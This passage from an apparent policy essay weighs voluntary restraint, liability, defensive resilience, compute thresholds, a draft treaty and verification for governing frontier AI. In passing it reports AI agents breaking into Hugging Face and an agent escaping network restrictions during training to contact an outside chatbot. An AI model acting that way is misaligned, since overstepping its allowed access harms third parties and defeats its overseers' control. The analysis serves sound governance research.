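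*Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force a month after the meeting. The voluntary promise made at Asilomar held. The convention was binding but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. The gain from cheating and the chance that others would notice mattered more than whether a promise was legally binding.

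### Technologies that people slowed down

Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that restraint like that shown at Asilomar is ordinary. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering, gene drives and human cloning. In one case, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

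Grace thinks people overrate the economic forces behind technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If neglect alone could delay such a valuable drug by eleven years, she suggests, deliberate delay can't be hopeless.

Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, later collected cases that met stricter criteria. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for people who expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at US$1 trillion to US$10 trillion a year by mid-century. Korzekwa's *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023) draws on case studies of geoengineering,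 nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

Many of Grace's examples involve compulsion. The strep A ban was an order from a regulator, and the scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison. Her list is therefore weak evidence that people will voluntarily hold back an attractive technology. It is better evidence that effective restraint doesn't need authoritarian power, because democracies slowed most of these technologies with ordinary regulators and licences. She also chose cases in which restraint had worked, and few of them offered a quick, decisive advantage over a rival. Nuclear weapons did, and nine countries have them despite international agreement to limit their spread.

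### Pledges and pauses at AI companies

Frontier AI companies compete much harder than the biologists of 1974 did. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

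Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year, though no law required it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

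On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI responded with a much broader pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. By late October it was moving its frontier model training offline, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026).

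Shelving a flagship model is expensive, so these pauses were more than public relations. But each company was reacting mainly to failures it could see in its own systems, and each decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI's rivals didn't stop when it did. Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop for some weeks to fix a known fault, but little evidence of whether it would stop for years because of a forecast.

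Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed something more lasting in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, the proposal's three steps are outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry had no need to slow down. Accepting evaluators does little to weaken a company's competitive position, while slowing down could lose it the lead. American antitrust law may also hinder coordination between companies, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products.

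On 29 September the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names them as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
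- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

None of these layers obliges a company to slow down or stop. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. It also has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

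The companies have since accepted dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that they had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment is softer for the board committees, which are supposed to get problems fixed. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same day in January. A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around then, because it has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

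A public promise can have some legal force even without an enforcement clause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. If a company advertised its audits to customers and then skipped them, the FTC could treat that as deception.

### Why a developer races

A simple game shows why promises to slow down are hard to keep. Two developers each choose to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 6, because both have time to make their systems safe. If both race, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. The last column of the table shows what happens if a developer that races can expect to pay damages of 5.

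| The other developer | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing | Payoff from racing, less liability of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Races | 0 | 3 | −2 |

Without liability, each developer does better by racing, because it gets 10 rather than 6 if the other pauses and 3 rather than 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 3, although each would get 6 if both paused. Anthropic's new condition is consistent with this game, because a company with a large lead loses much less by pausing alone.

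Developers can still keep their promises to pause if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each pauses until the other races, and after that always races. Let *q* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Pausing throughout yields 6/(1 − *q*). Racing now yields 10, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 10 + 3*q*/(1 − *q*). Pausing is at least as good when *q* is 4/7 or more, about 57 per cent. The biologists of 1974 easily met this condition, since they would need one another's reviews and recommendations for decades. A developer that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest expects no next round, so the threat of retaliation won't deter it from racing.

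A developer's choice can also change if it fears its own system. If racing alone were worth only 5, because the winner might lose control of what it had built, each developer would pause as long as it was sure the other would too. Outside auditors could provide that assurance. With the original payoffs, a developer would race whether the auditors found the other racing or paused. So the usefulness of the accord's audits depends partly on how dangerous the companies think their own work is.

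### Making developers pay

Liability directly lowers the payoff from racing. With an expected cost of 5, a developer that races gets 5 if the other pauses and −2 if the other races, so pausing is better in both cases. The same is true for any expected cost above 4. Between 3 and 4, each developer would want to race if the other paused and to pause if the other raced, so one of them might well race alone. Below 3, both would race as before.

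The cost of 5 is an expected cost, which is the chance of having to pay multiplied by the amount. A 10 per cent chance of owing 50 would be enough. But a company that owns only 20 can't lose more than 20, so its expected cost is 2 and it races. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The problem is worst for the largest disasters, and after an extinction nobody would be alive to bring a claim.

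Compulsory insurance helps with part of this. If the law requires cover for the full 50, the company has to pay for the risk in advance, and the insurer has a reason to inspect its safeguards. But private insurers would not cover the worst accidents at American nuclear plants, so when Congress set up insurance for the plants in 1957, it capped what operators could owe and left part of the risk with the public. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for a smaller accident that could easily have been an uninsurable one, so that companies pay for their near misses while they still have the money.

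Liability is also compulsion, but the state applies it to a firm after the harm and doesn't have to approve the work beforehand. It is mild by the five marks of an ordinary rule. The law is general, a court gives its reasons, a higher court can overturn its ruling, and only the defendant pays. Nobody has to watch the population, since the claimant's lawyers look through the company's own records. But a case can take years, the claimant has to prove which model caused the harm, and a foreign developer may ignore the judgment. Baker Botts reports that the US federal task force is looking at whether existing liability laws can be used to hold AI companies to account.

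### Defence first

Restraint and liability work on developers and do little about a criminal who already has a capable model. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. Examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps against airborne disease, and software with mathematically provable security. He called this approach d/acc, where "acc" means acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

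Buterin admitted in a follow-up essay in January 2025 that such defences might come too late if superintelligence were only a few years away. He suggested liability as the next step, but he too kept compulsion as a last resort. If liability failed, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risk. Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands.

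Their main argument is that nonproliferation depends on a single barrier. Nuclear controls can rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are well known, and they estimate that public models are at most a few months behind the best private ones. A government trying to stop AI from spreading would have to license model releases and restrict open weights. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, the barrier would fail and society would have no other defence prepared.

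Narayanan and Kapoor take their favourite precedent from computer security. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years. Attackers and defenders both used them, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the early internet was rough, with 15-year-olds able to bring down major websites. For biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they had advice from AI.

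*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes restricting AI chips and open-weight models with advanced abilities in virology or cyberattack. It also recommends building resilience, so its dispute with those who favour defence is over whether defence is enough by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Resilience can also involve compulsion. If DNA suppliers can choose whether to screen orders, an attacker can use one that doesn't, so somebody will eventually propose a law requiring screening.

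Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have done so little to build resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US government is bad at all of this. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may find it satisfying to see those companies bear the burden. This weakens the case for resilience as a practical alternative, because a measure that nobody carries out can't be as effective as restrictions.

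### The PHP flaws

A test came in October 2026 with a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. When a request used up the available memory, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker who carefully prepared this data could run commands on the server without a password.

PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). They had few resources, and Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) counts only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, paid for a security audit in 2024, but the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says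 the budget limited it to the most critical code. Most of the web depends on PHP, and this is the underinvestment that Narayanan and Kapoor complain of.

On 30 July 2026, researchers at Calif, a Californian security firm, began examining PHP with an OpenAI model at the foundation's request. By 11 August they had found a flaw that attackers could exploit. OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026) reports that Ryan Austin, who found it, said he had used no special models or tools unavailable to others. If so, reserving the most advanced models for approved users would not have stopped criminals from finding the flaw.

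The defenders now had a lead of about ten weeks, and they spent most of it changing the PHP engine. On 20 October, Calif accidentally published a video of an attack, as Hindustan Times' *AI-powered hackers exploit PHP flaw as Europe takes government websites offline* reported, so the foundation brought the patch forward by a day, to 21 October. Amazon had already recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, and nobody has explained how the attacker knew about them. The Vanguard USA reported that tens of thousands of attempts followed in the first 45 minutes, then millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

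Installing the patch was harder than writing it. Nearly a week later, scans reported in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) found 11.2 million PHP services running a fixed version and 32.5 million running a vulnerable one. More than 60 million others didn't reveal their version, and the figures are rough because some systems install a fix without changing the version number. Even if owners had updated 99 per cent of the 43.7 million services whose version was known, more than 400,000 would have stayed open to an attack that somebody has to write only once. Many services were running versions without regular support. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) says that the maintainers made emergency fixes for some of these versions, but not for the oldest.

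The confirmed damage was much smaller than these numbers suggest. The first proven success, on 24 October, was against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack, according to Clubic's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The security company Dream then found a group that had scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240, and broken into 24 of those and one management server. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (2026) adds that the group had AI tools, although nobody knows how much the tools helped. Dream estimates that the group could take over a chosen target in less than 15 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). More break-ins may come to light, since victims often notice late.

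The count was low partly because the attack was difficult, since it had to fit the exact version of PHP on the server, and partly because some protection didn't depend on millions of owners. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, turned on a defence for its customers, including those who pay nothing, about nine hours before the public announcement. This was faster than any patch, but it relies on one company standing between the public and much of the web, which fits badly with Buterin's hope for decentralised defences.

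Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP in *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws and that he sees no sign of a rise. But the time they need to turn a flaw into a working attack has fallen from months to hours or days. He expects a chaotic period, followed by better software as developers use the same AI tools before release. If he is right, defenders most need a head start during the next few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some modest measures, such as voluntary testing before release, because these give defenders time to prepare.

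### When milder means are enough

Voluntary restraint can be enough when developers are few, can see what the others are doing, expect to need one another later, and gain little by going first. Frontier AI has few developers, and the accord's auditors may make their conduct easier to see. But the gain from going first is enormous, so promises to slow down are unlikely to outlast the companies' immediate alarm about their own models.

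Liability is enough when a court can trace the harm to a firm and the firm or its insurer can pay for it. Break-ins by a company's own agents meet both conditions, but a catastrophe that kills millions doesn't, so damages for near misses would have to deter firms before one happens.

Defence is enough when protection arrives before most attacks and people can recover from the ones that get through. The PHP flaws met the second condition better than the first, because the owner of a hacked website can usually rebuild it. A new pathogen might meet neither condition, so the case for a binding rule is much stronger there, although the rule could be as narrow as compulsory screening by the companies that make DNA.

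Even where restraint, liability and defence fall short, they reduce how much the state has to compel. The six signatories of the White House accord have already agreed to outside audits and say it may make sense to write them into law. A law requiring the audits would add little to what the companies have promised, and it could start with a handful of firms.

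## Choosing whom a rule binds: developers, chip suppliers or everyone

A legal duty to hire auditors might bind ten companies, while a ban on owning certain software would bind everyone with a computer. Both rules might have the same aim, but the ban would restrict liberty far more, mostly because it would apply to so many more people.

One reason to bind a few companies rather than everyone is that inspectors will wrongly suspect fewer people. If they wrongly suspect one in a thousand of those they watch each year, they will make a mistake about once a century when watching ten companies. With 100 million computer owners to watch, they would wrongly suspect 100,000 people a year, and police would search some of those people's homes. Large companies also have lawyers who can contest an order, while most individuals don't.

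A rule that binds only a few suppliers can still deprive millions of people of a product, and a government with power over those suppliers can press them for favours unrelated to safety. But the customers don't have to let officials into their homes. Such a rule needs a chokepoint, a stage of production that few actors control.

### Fissile material and illegal drugs

Nuclear weapons have the best-known chokepoint, since a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, count more than 700 declared nuclear facilities that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors. The people who run them must follow strict rules that hardly anyone else notices. The controls are imperfect, since several states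 have built bombs despite them, and centrifuges have made enrichment plants much smaller and easier to hide. But no private person is known to have made a nuclear weapon in the eighty years since Hiroshima.

Governments that banned drugs had no such chokepoint. People can grow cannabis in a cupboard, and neither the dealer nor the buyer has reason to call the police, so police rely on informers, wiretaps and searches. American police made about 1.5 million drug arrests in 2019, mostly for possession. In 1992 federal agents pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house in Oregon to check for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that this was a search and required a warrant. Drugs stayed widely available despite this intrusion.

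Congress targeted a chokepoint in the methamphetamine trade. Home laboratories were making the drug from a common cold medicine, so a 2006 law required pharmacies to keep the medicine behind the counter and record every buyer's name. Home laboratories became rarer for some years, but Mexican producers took over the market, and people who buy the medicine still have to show identification.

AI has something in common with both cases. Advanced chips are at least as hard to make as enriched uranium. A finished model is a file, which is even easier to spread than a drug because the person who passes it on still has it.

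### Four levels of control

A government could bind people at any of four levels.

| Level | Who has to comply | What a rule can do | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | A handful of companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan | Stop or ration new chips, or track each one | People who already own chips |
| Data centres | Operators, and customers who rent many chips | Separate permitted uses from forbidden ones | Owners of clusters too small to find |
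| Developers above a threshold | Companies that train the largest models | Require tests, audits and reports, or forbid a training run | Developers of smaller but capable models |
| Users | Potentially everyone with a computer | Forbid possession or certain uses | Anyone the police don't catch |

The rules that bind the fewest people are also the least precise. Krueger's proposal to stop making advanced AI chips, for example, would also take them away from medical researchers and weather forecasters. A rule on data centres can let such work continue, but inspectors then have to know what the chips are doing. Legislators in Europe and the United States have so far placed their main safety duties on developers.

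### Thresholds in current law

These laws identify the developers mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP is 100 trillion trillion operations.

| Law | Training compute | Further conditions | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | The European Commission may also designate a model for its capabilities | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties |
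| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Annual revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |

The European figures come from the European Commission's *Article 51*, and the Californian ones from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that Illinois adopted the Californian numbers and that New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. The audits start in 2028 under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A hobbyist will not cross any of these thresholds by accident, because 10^26 operations would take centuries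 on $500,000 worth of chips.

Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it. A developer does know roughly how much compute it is about to buy. California's law requires the officials who review its definitions to consider whether a developer can determine in advance if the law applies, and whether outsiders can check.

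Training compute is already an unreliable measure of danger. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capability score. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24, which is below it. xAI's Grok 4 scores 147, but Epoch estimates that its training took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a figure Epoch admits is speculative. California's threshold therefore covers Grok 4 but misses a later model that does as well with roughly a ninetieth of the compute. The European Commission could still designate Kimi based on its capabilities, which makes the European rule harder to evade but gives officials more discretion.

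The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a dangerous model before it sells anything. California would require such a laboratory to report serious incidents but not to publish a safety framework.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold will grow from a handful now to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many will come from the same companies, so the number of companies bound by the rules should grow more slowly. The law firm also notes that the state laws cover any developer, wherever it is based, whose models people can use in those states.

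### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They have drafted an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards it for as long as safety research needs, possibly decades. Its limits on training are far stricter than those in any current law:

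- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above the main limit, and anyone can download many of these.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Training below 10^22 FLOP needs no permission.

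The ban would cover a training run one-twentieth the size of GPT-4's. It could exempt safe applications, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The treaty would also limit who may hold chips without supervision. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, although some would have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

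The figure of 16 H100s is a compromise. Very few individuals own that many, and on the authors' assumptions such a cluster would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the authors think that finding a cluster of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. They think governments can easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000.

The treaty provisions described so far bind companies and a few rich enthusiasts. The treaty also restricts research that would make AI more capable, which limits what individuals may investigate and publish. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. They accept the restriction and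 the risk of abuse because a limit on chips alone would not last.

### How long a chokepoint on chips would last

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a cluster that is harmless today may not stay harmless. A short calculation shows roughly how quickly this could happen.

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so 16 chips deliver

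16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year.

The capability needs 2,500 times as much compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* each year, the gap closes after *t* years, where *r*^*t* = 2,500, so *t* = ln 2,500 / ln *r*. The table also gives the result for 1,000 chips, which a determined group might manage to hide, and for a single chip costing about $30,000.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1,000 chips | 16 chips | 1 chip |
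|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 years | 7.1 years | 9.6 years |
| 6 times | 2.1 years | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |
| 60 times | 0.9 years | 1.9 years | 2.6 years |

These are the dates when somebody could start training, which would take another year. With threefold improvement each year, going from 16 chips to one delays the start by only two and a half years.

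The assumptions about the chips matter even less. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, so their 16 chips deliver about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. This reduces the gap from a factor of 2,500 to a factor of 1,000, which would still take 6.3 years to close if it shrank threefold each year.

The result depends mainly on *r*, and researchers disagree widely about its value. The figure of three comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three similar estimates, including a guess of about four from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method that puts many tests on a common scale, and estimated roughly six.

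The two highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, its author fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The median of the lines gives 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60. This kind of measurement suits a chokepoint because it tracks how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. But newer models may score well partly because developers have tuned them to the tests, which would make the rate look too high. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. For 16 chips, that interval runs from eighteen months to eleven years.

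### What would break the calculation

The calculation assumes that the gains continue at a steady rate under a ban, but researchers made them during a race, often by running experiments on thousands of chips. A treaty that stopped those experiments would probably slow progress. If it cut the gain to 1.5 times a year, 16 chips would need 19 years. This is a strong argument for restricting research as well as chips, if the restriction works. But cheating would be hard to detect, because a researcher can test some ideas on a small computer.

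Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, access to that data would matter a great deal.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery during a ban would shorten the 7.1 years in the table by nearly two years. AI systems that do AI research might speed up progress more generally.

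But the methods that made large training runs more efficient may not work as well on small clusters. Some capabilities may require a model too large for 16 chips to train, however good the method. The calculation would then underestimate how long the chokepoint lasts.

Better hardware has a smaller effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Because the treaty limits computing capacity, cheaper chips would let more people own an unmonitored cluster without increasing what each cluster could do. After seven years at that rate, the $500,000 cluster would cost about $80,000.

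### When the time runs out

A rule on a few suppliers may therefore work against small clusters for between two and seven years. After that, the government can let the rule lapse, rely on defences that people have built in the meantime, or extend the rule to ordinary computer owners.

Opponents of compulsion have a good point when they claim that an effective rule needs mass surveillance. The claim is wrong at the start, when only large data centres matter, but it could become true later. Scher and colleagues write that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if efficiency kept improving, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable in any case.

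A chokepoint that holds for only a few years can still be worthwhile. PHP's defenders had about ten weeks, while four years would be long enough to make DNA suppliers screen their orders or to replace a lot of old software. But the delay helps only if somebody uses it, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that governments rarely do. A legislator who proposes a chokepoint should have to explain what defenses will be in place when it fails.

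Existing laws avoid the dilemma by following the frontier. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models at the frontier. As developers train larger models, this will tend to raise the threshold and keep the number of companies covered small. A rule aimed at a fixed danger has to lower its threshold as algorithms improve. *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency that could lower the limit on compute for this reason. To offset a threefold improvement in algorithms each year, the agency would have to cut the limit by more than 99 per cent in five years.

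California's legislature acknowledged a gap in its law, finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that this may require more legislation. The European Commission must amend its thresholds when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, but Article 51 does not specify whether to raise or lower them.

Supporters of rules on developers can reply that the most capable models will keep needing huge numbers of chips. A developer with 100,000 chips can use more efficient methods too, so someone with 16 stays far behind. This is reassuring about dangers that depend on relative strength. For example, a criminal with a weaker model may achieve little against a bank that uses a stronger one to find its own security flaws. The argument is much less reassuring about pathogens, because a model that can help someone make one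 doesn't become less dangerous when a better model appears.

The reply also doesn't work for anyone who wants a complete halt. Under MIRI's treaty, the large data centres would stop improving their models while people with small clusters were catching up.

### Models that anyone can download

The calculation applies only if people have to train a dangerous model themselves. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, others can run it without training it. Under the draft treaty, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, with 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, could run a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

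Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap may be larger for the most worrying abilities. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that an analysis of 16 October 2026 put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, compared with six to ten for earlier models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the true gap is almost twice as large as public tests show.

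Even a lag of a year would be shorter than most of the times in the table. The lag still gives defenders some warning, and the stronger models remain closed. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Defenders also benefit from open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports.

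There is still a chokepoint before publication, because hardly anyone can train these models. Sixteen chips that together perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year would have needed 29 years to train Kimi K2.5. But the leading open models of late 2025 and January 2026 whose training compute Epoch has estimated took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the European and the Californian thresholds. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

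A threshold of 10^24 FLOP, like the one in the draft treaty, would cover all of these models while binding only companies and well-funded laboratories. Most of the models' developers are Chinese, so American or European legislators could not enforce it without China's cooperation. The threshold would also raise the legal question of whether a state may forbid someone to publish a model's weights.

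## Checking compliance without watching the population

A limit on training compute or cluster size needs verification, meaning checks that people are keeping to the rule or agreement. Opponents of compulsion expect these checks to lead to mass surveillance. Whether they do depends on what inspectors learn, about whom, and what else someone could do with the information.

### False alarms

Suppose a government has a detector that catches 99 per cent of people plotting a catastrophe and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everybody else. If 100 of a country's 330 million people are plotters, it finds 99 of them and flags about 330,000 innocent people. Only one flagged person in about 3,300 is a plotter. If an officer needs ten hours to clear each innocent person, the work will keep roughly 1,800 officers busy for a year.

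If inspectors apply an equally accurate detector to 500 large data centres, they get about one false alarm in every two rounds of checks. If five of the 500 are breaking the rule, about ten of every eleven alarms are genuine.

The police could give everyone they flagged a second test. If the two tests made independent errors, only about 330 innocent people would fail both. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent. For example, a chemistry teacher who orders odd reagents is likely to look suspicious both times.

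Real detectors for data centres are also worse than this imaginary one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy where operators cooperate, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Even if 5 per cent of honest data centres set off an alarm, inspectors would have about 25 places to visit after each round, while the same error rate in a system that monitored the population would flag 16.5 million people.

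The comparison is limited because the two searches have different targets. Checks on data centres can reveal a large training run but miss a small team running stolen or openly published weights on a few chips. The universal monitoring Bostrom imagined would cover that team, although the police would have to pick it out from the false alarms.

The table compares the main methods of checking large clusters. Its last column draws on Ansari's ratings and those in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

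| Method | What the inspector learns | What else the information could be used for | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Which companies own large numbers of chips, and where | Choosing targets for sabotage, or starving a critic's company of chips | Possible soon with existing technology |
| On-site inspection | Whether a company's chips are where it reported them, and whatever else is in view | Industrial espionage | In use |
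| Customer checks | Who rents a lot of computing, and who owns those firms | Investigating customers for unrelated reasons | In use for chip buyers, newer for cloud customers |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is running | Mapping a rival's or a foreign state's computing | Early commercial use |
| Workload monitoring | How much a cluster computes, and perhaps what kind of work it does | Stealing trade secrets, or policing what models people train | Designs and laboratory tests |
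| Cryptographic proofs | Whether a declared training run kept to the rule | Very little, if the proof works | Research |

### Counting chips

A chip registry starts at the factory, where the maker gives each chip a unique number. Everyone who sells or moves the chip reports the change, and the owner of a large cluster declares the cluster's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that chip producers should also register their factories with a central verifier. This is feasible because, as Ansari notes, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide were making chips of the relevant generations in 2023.

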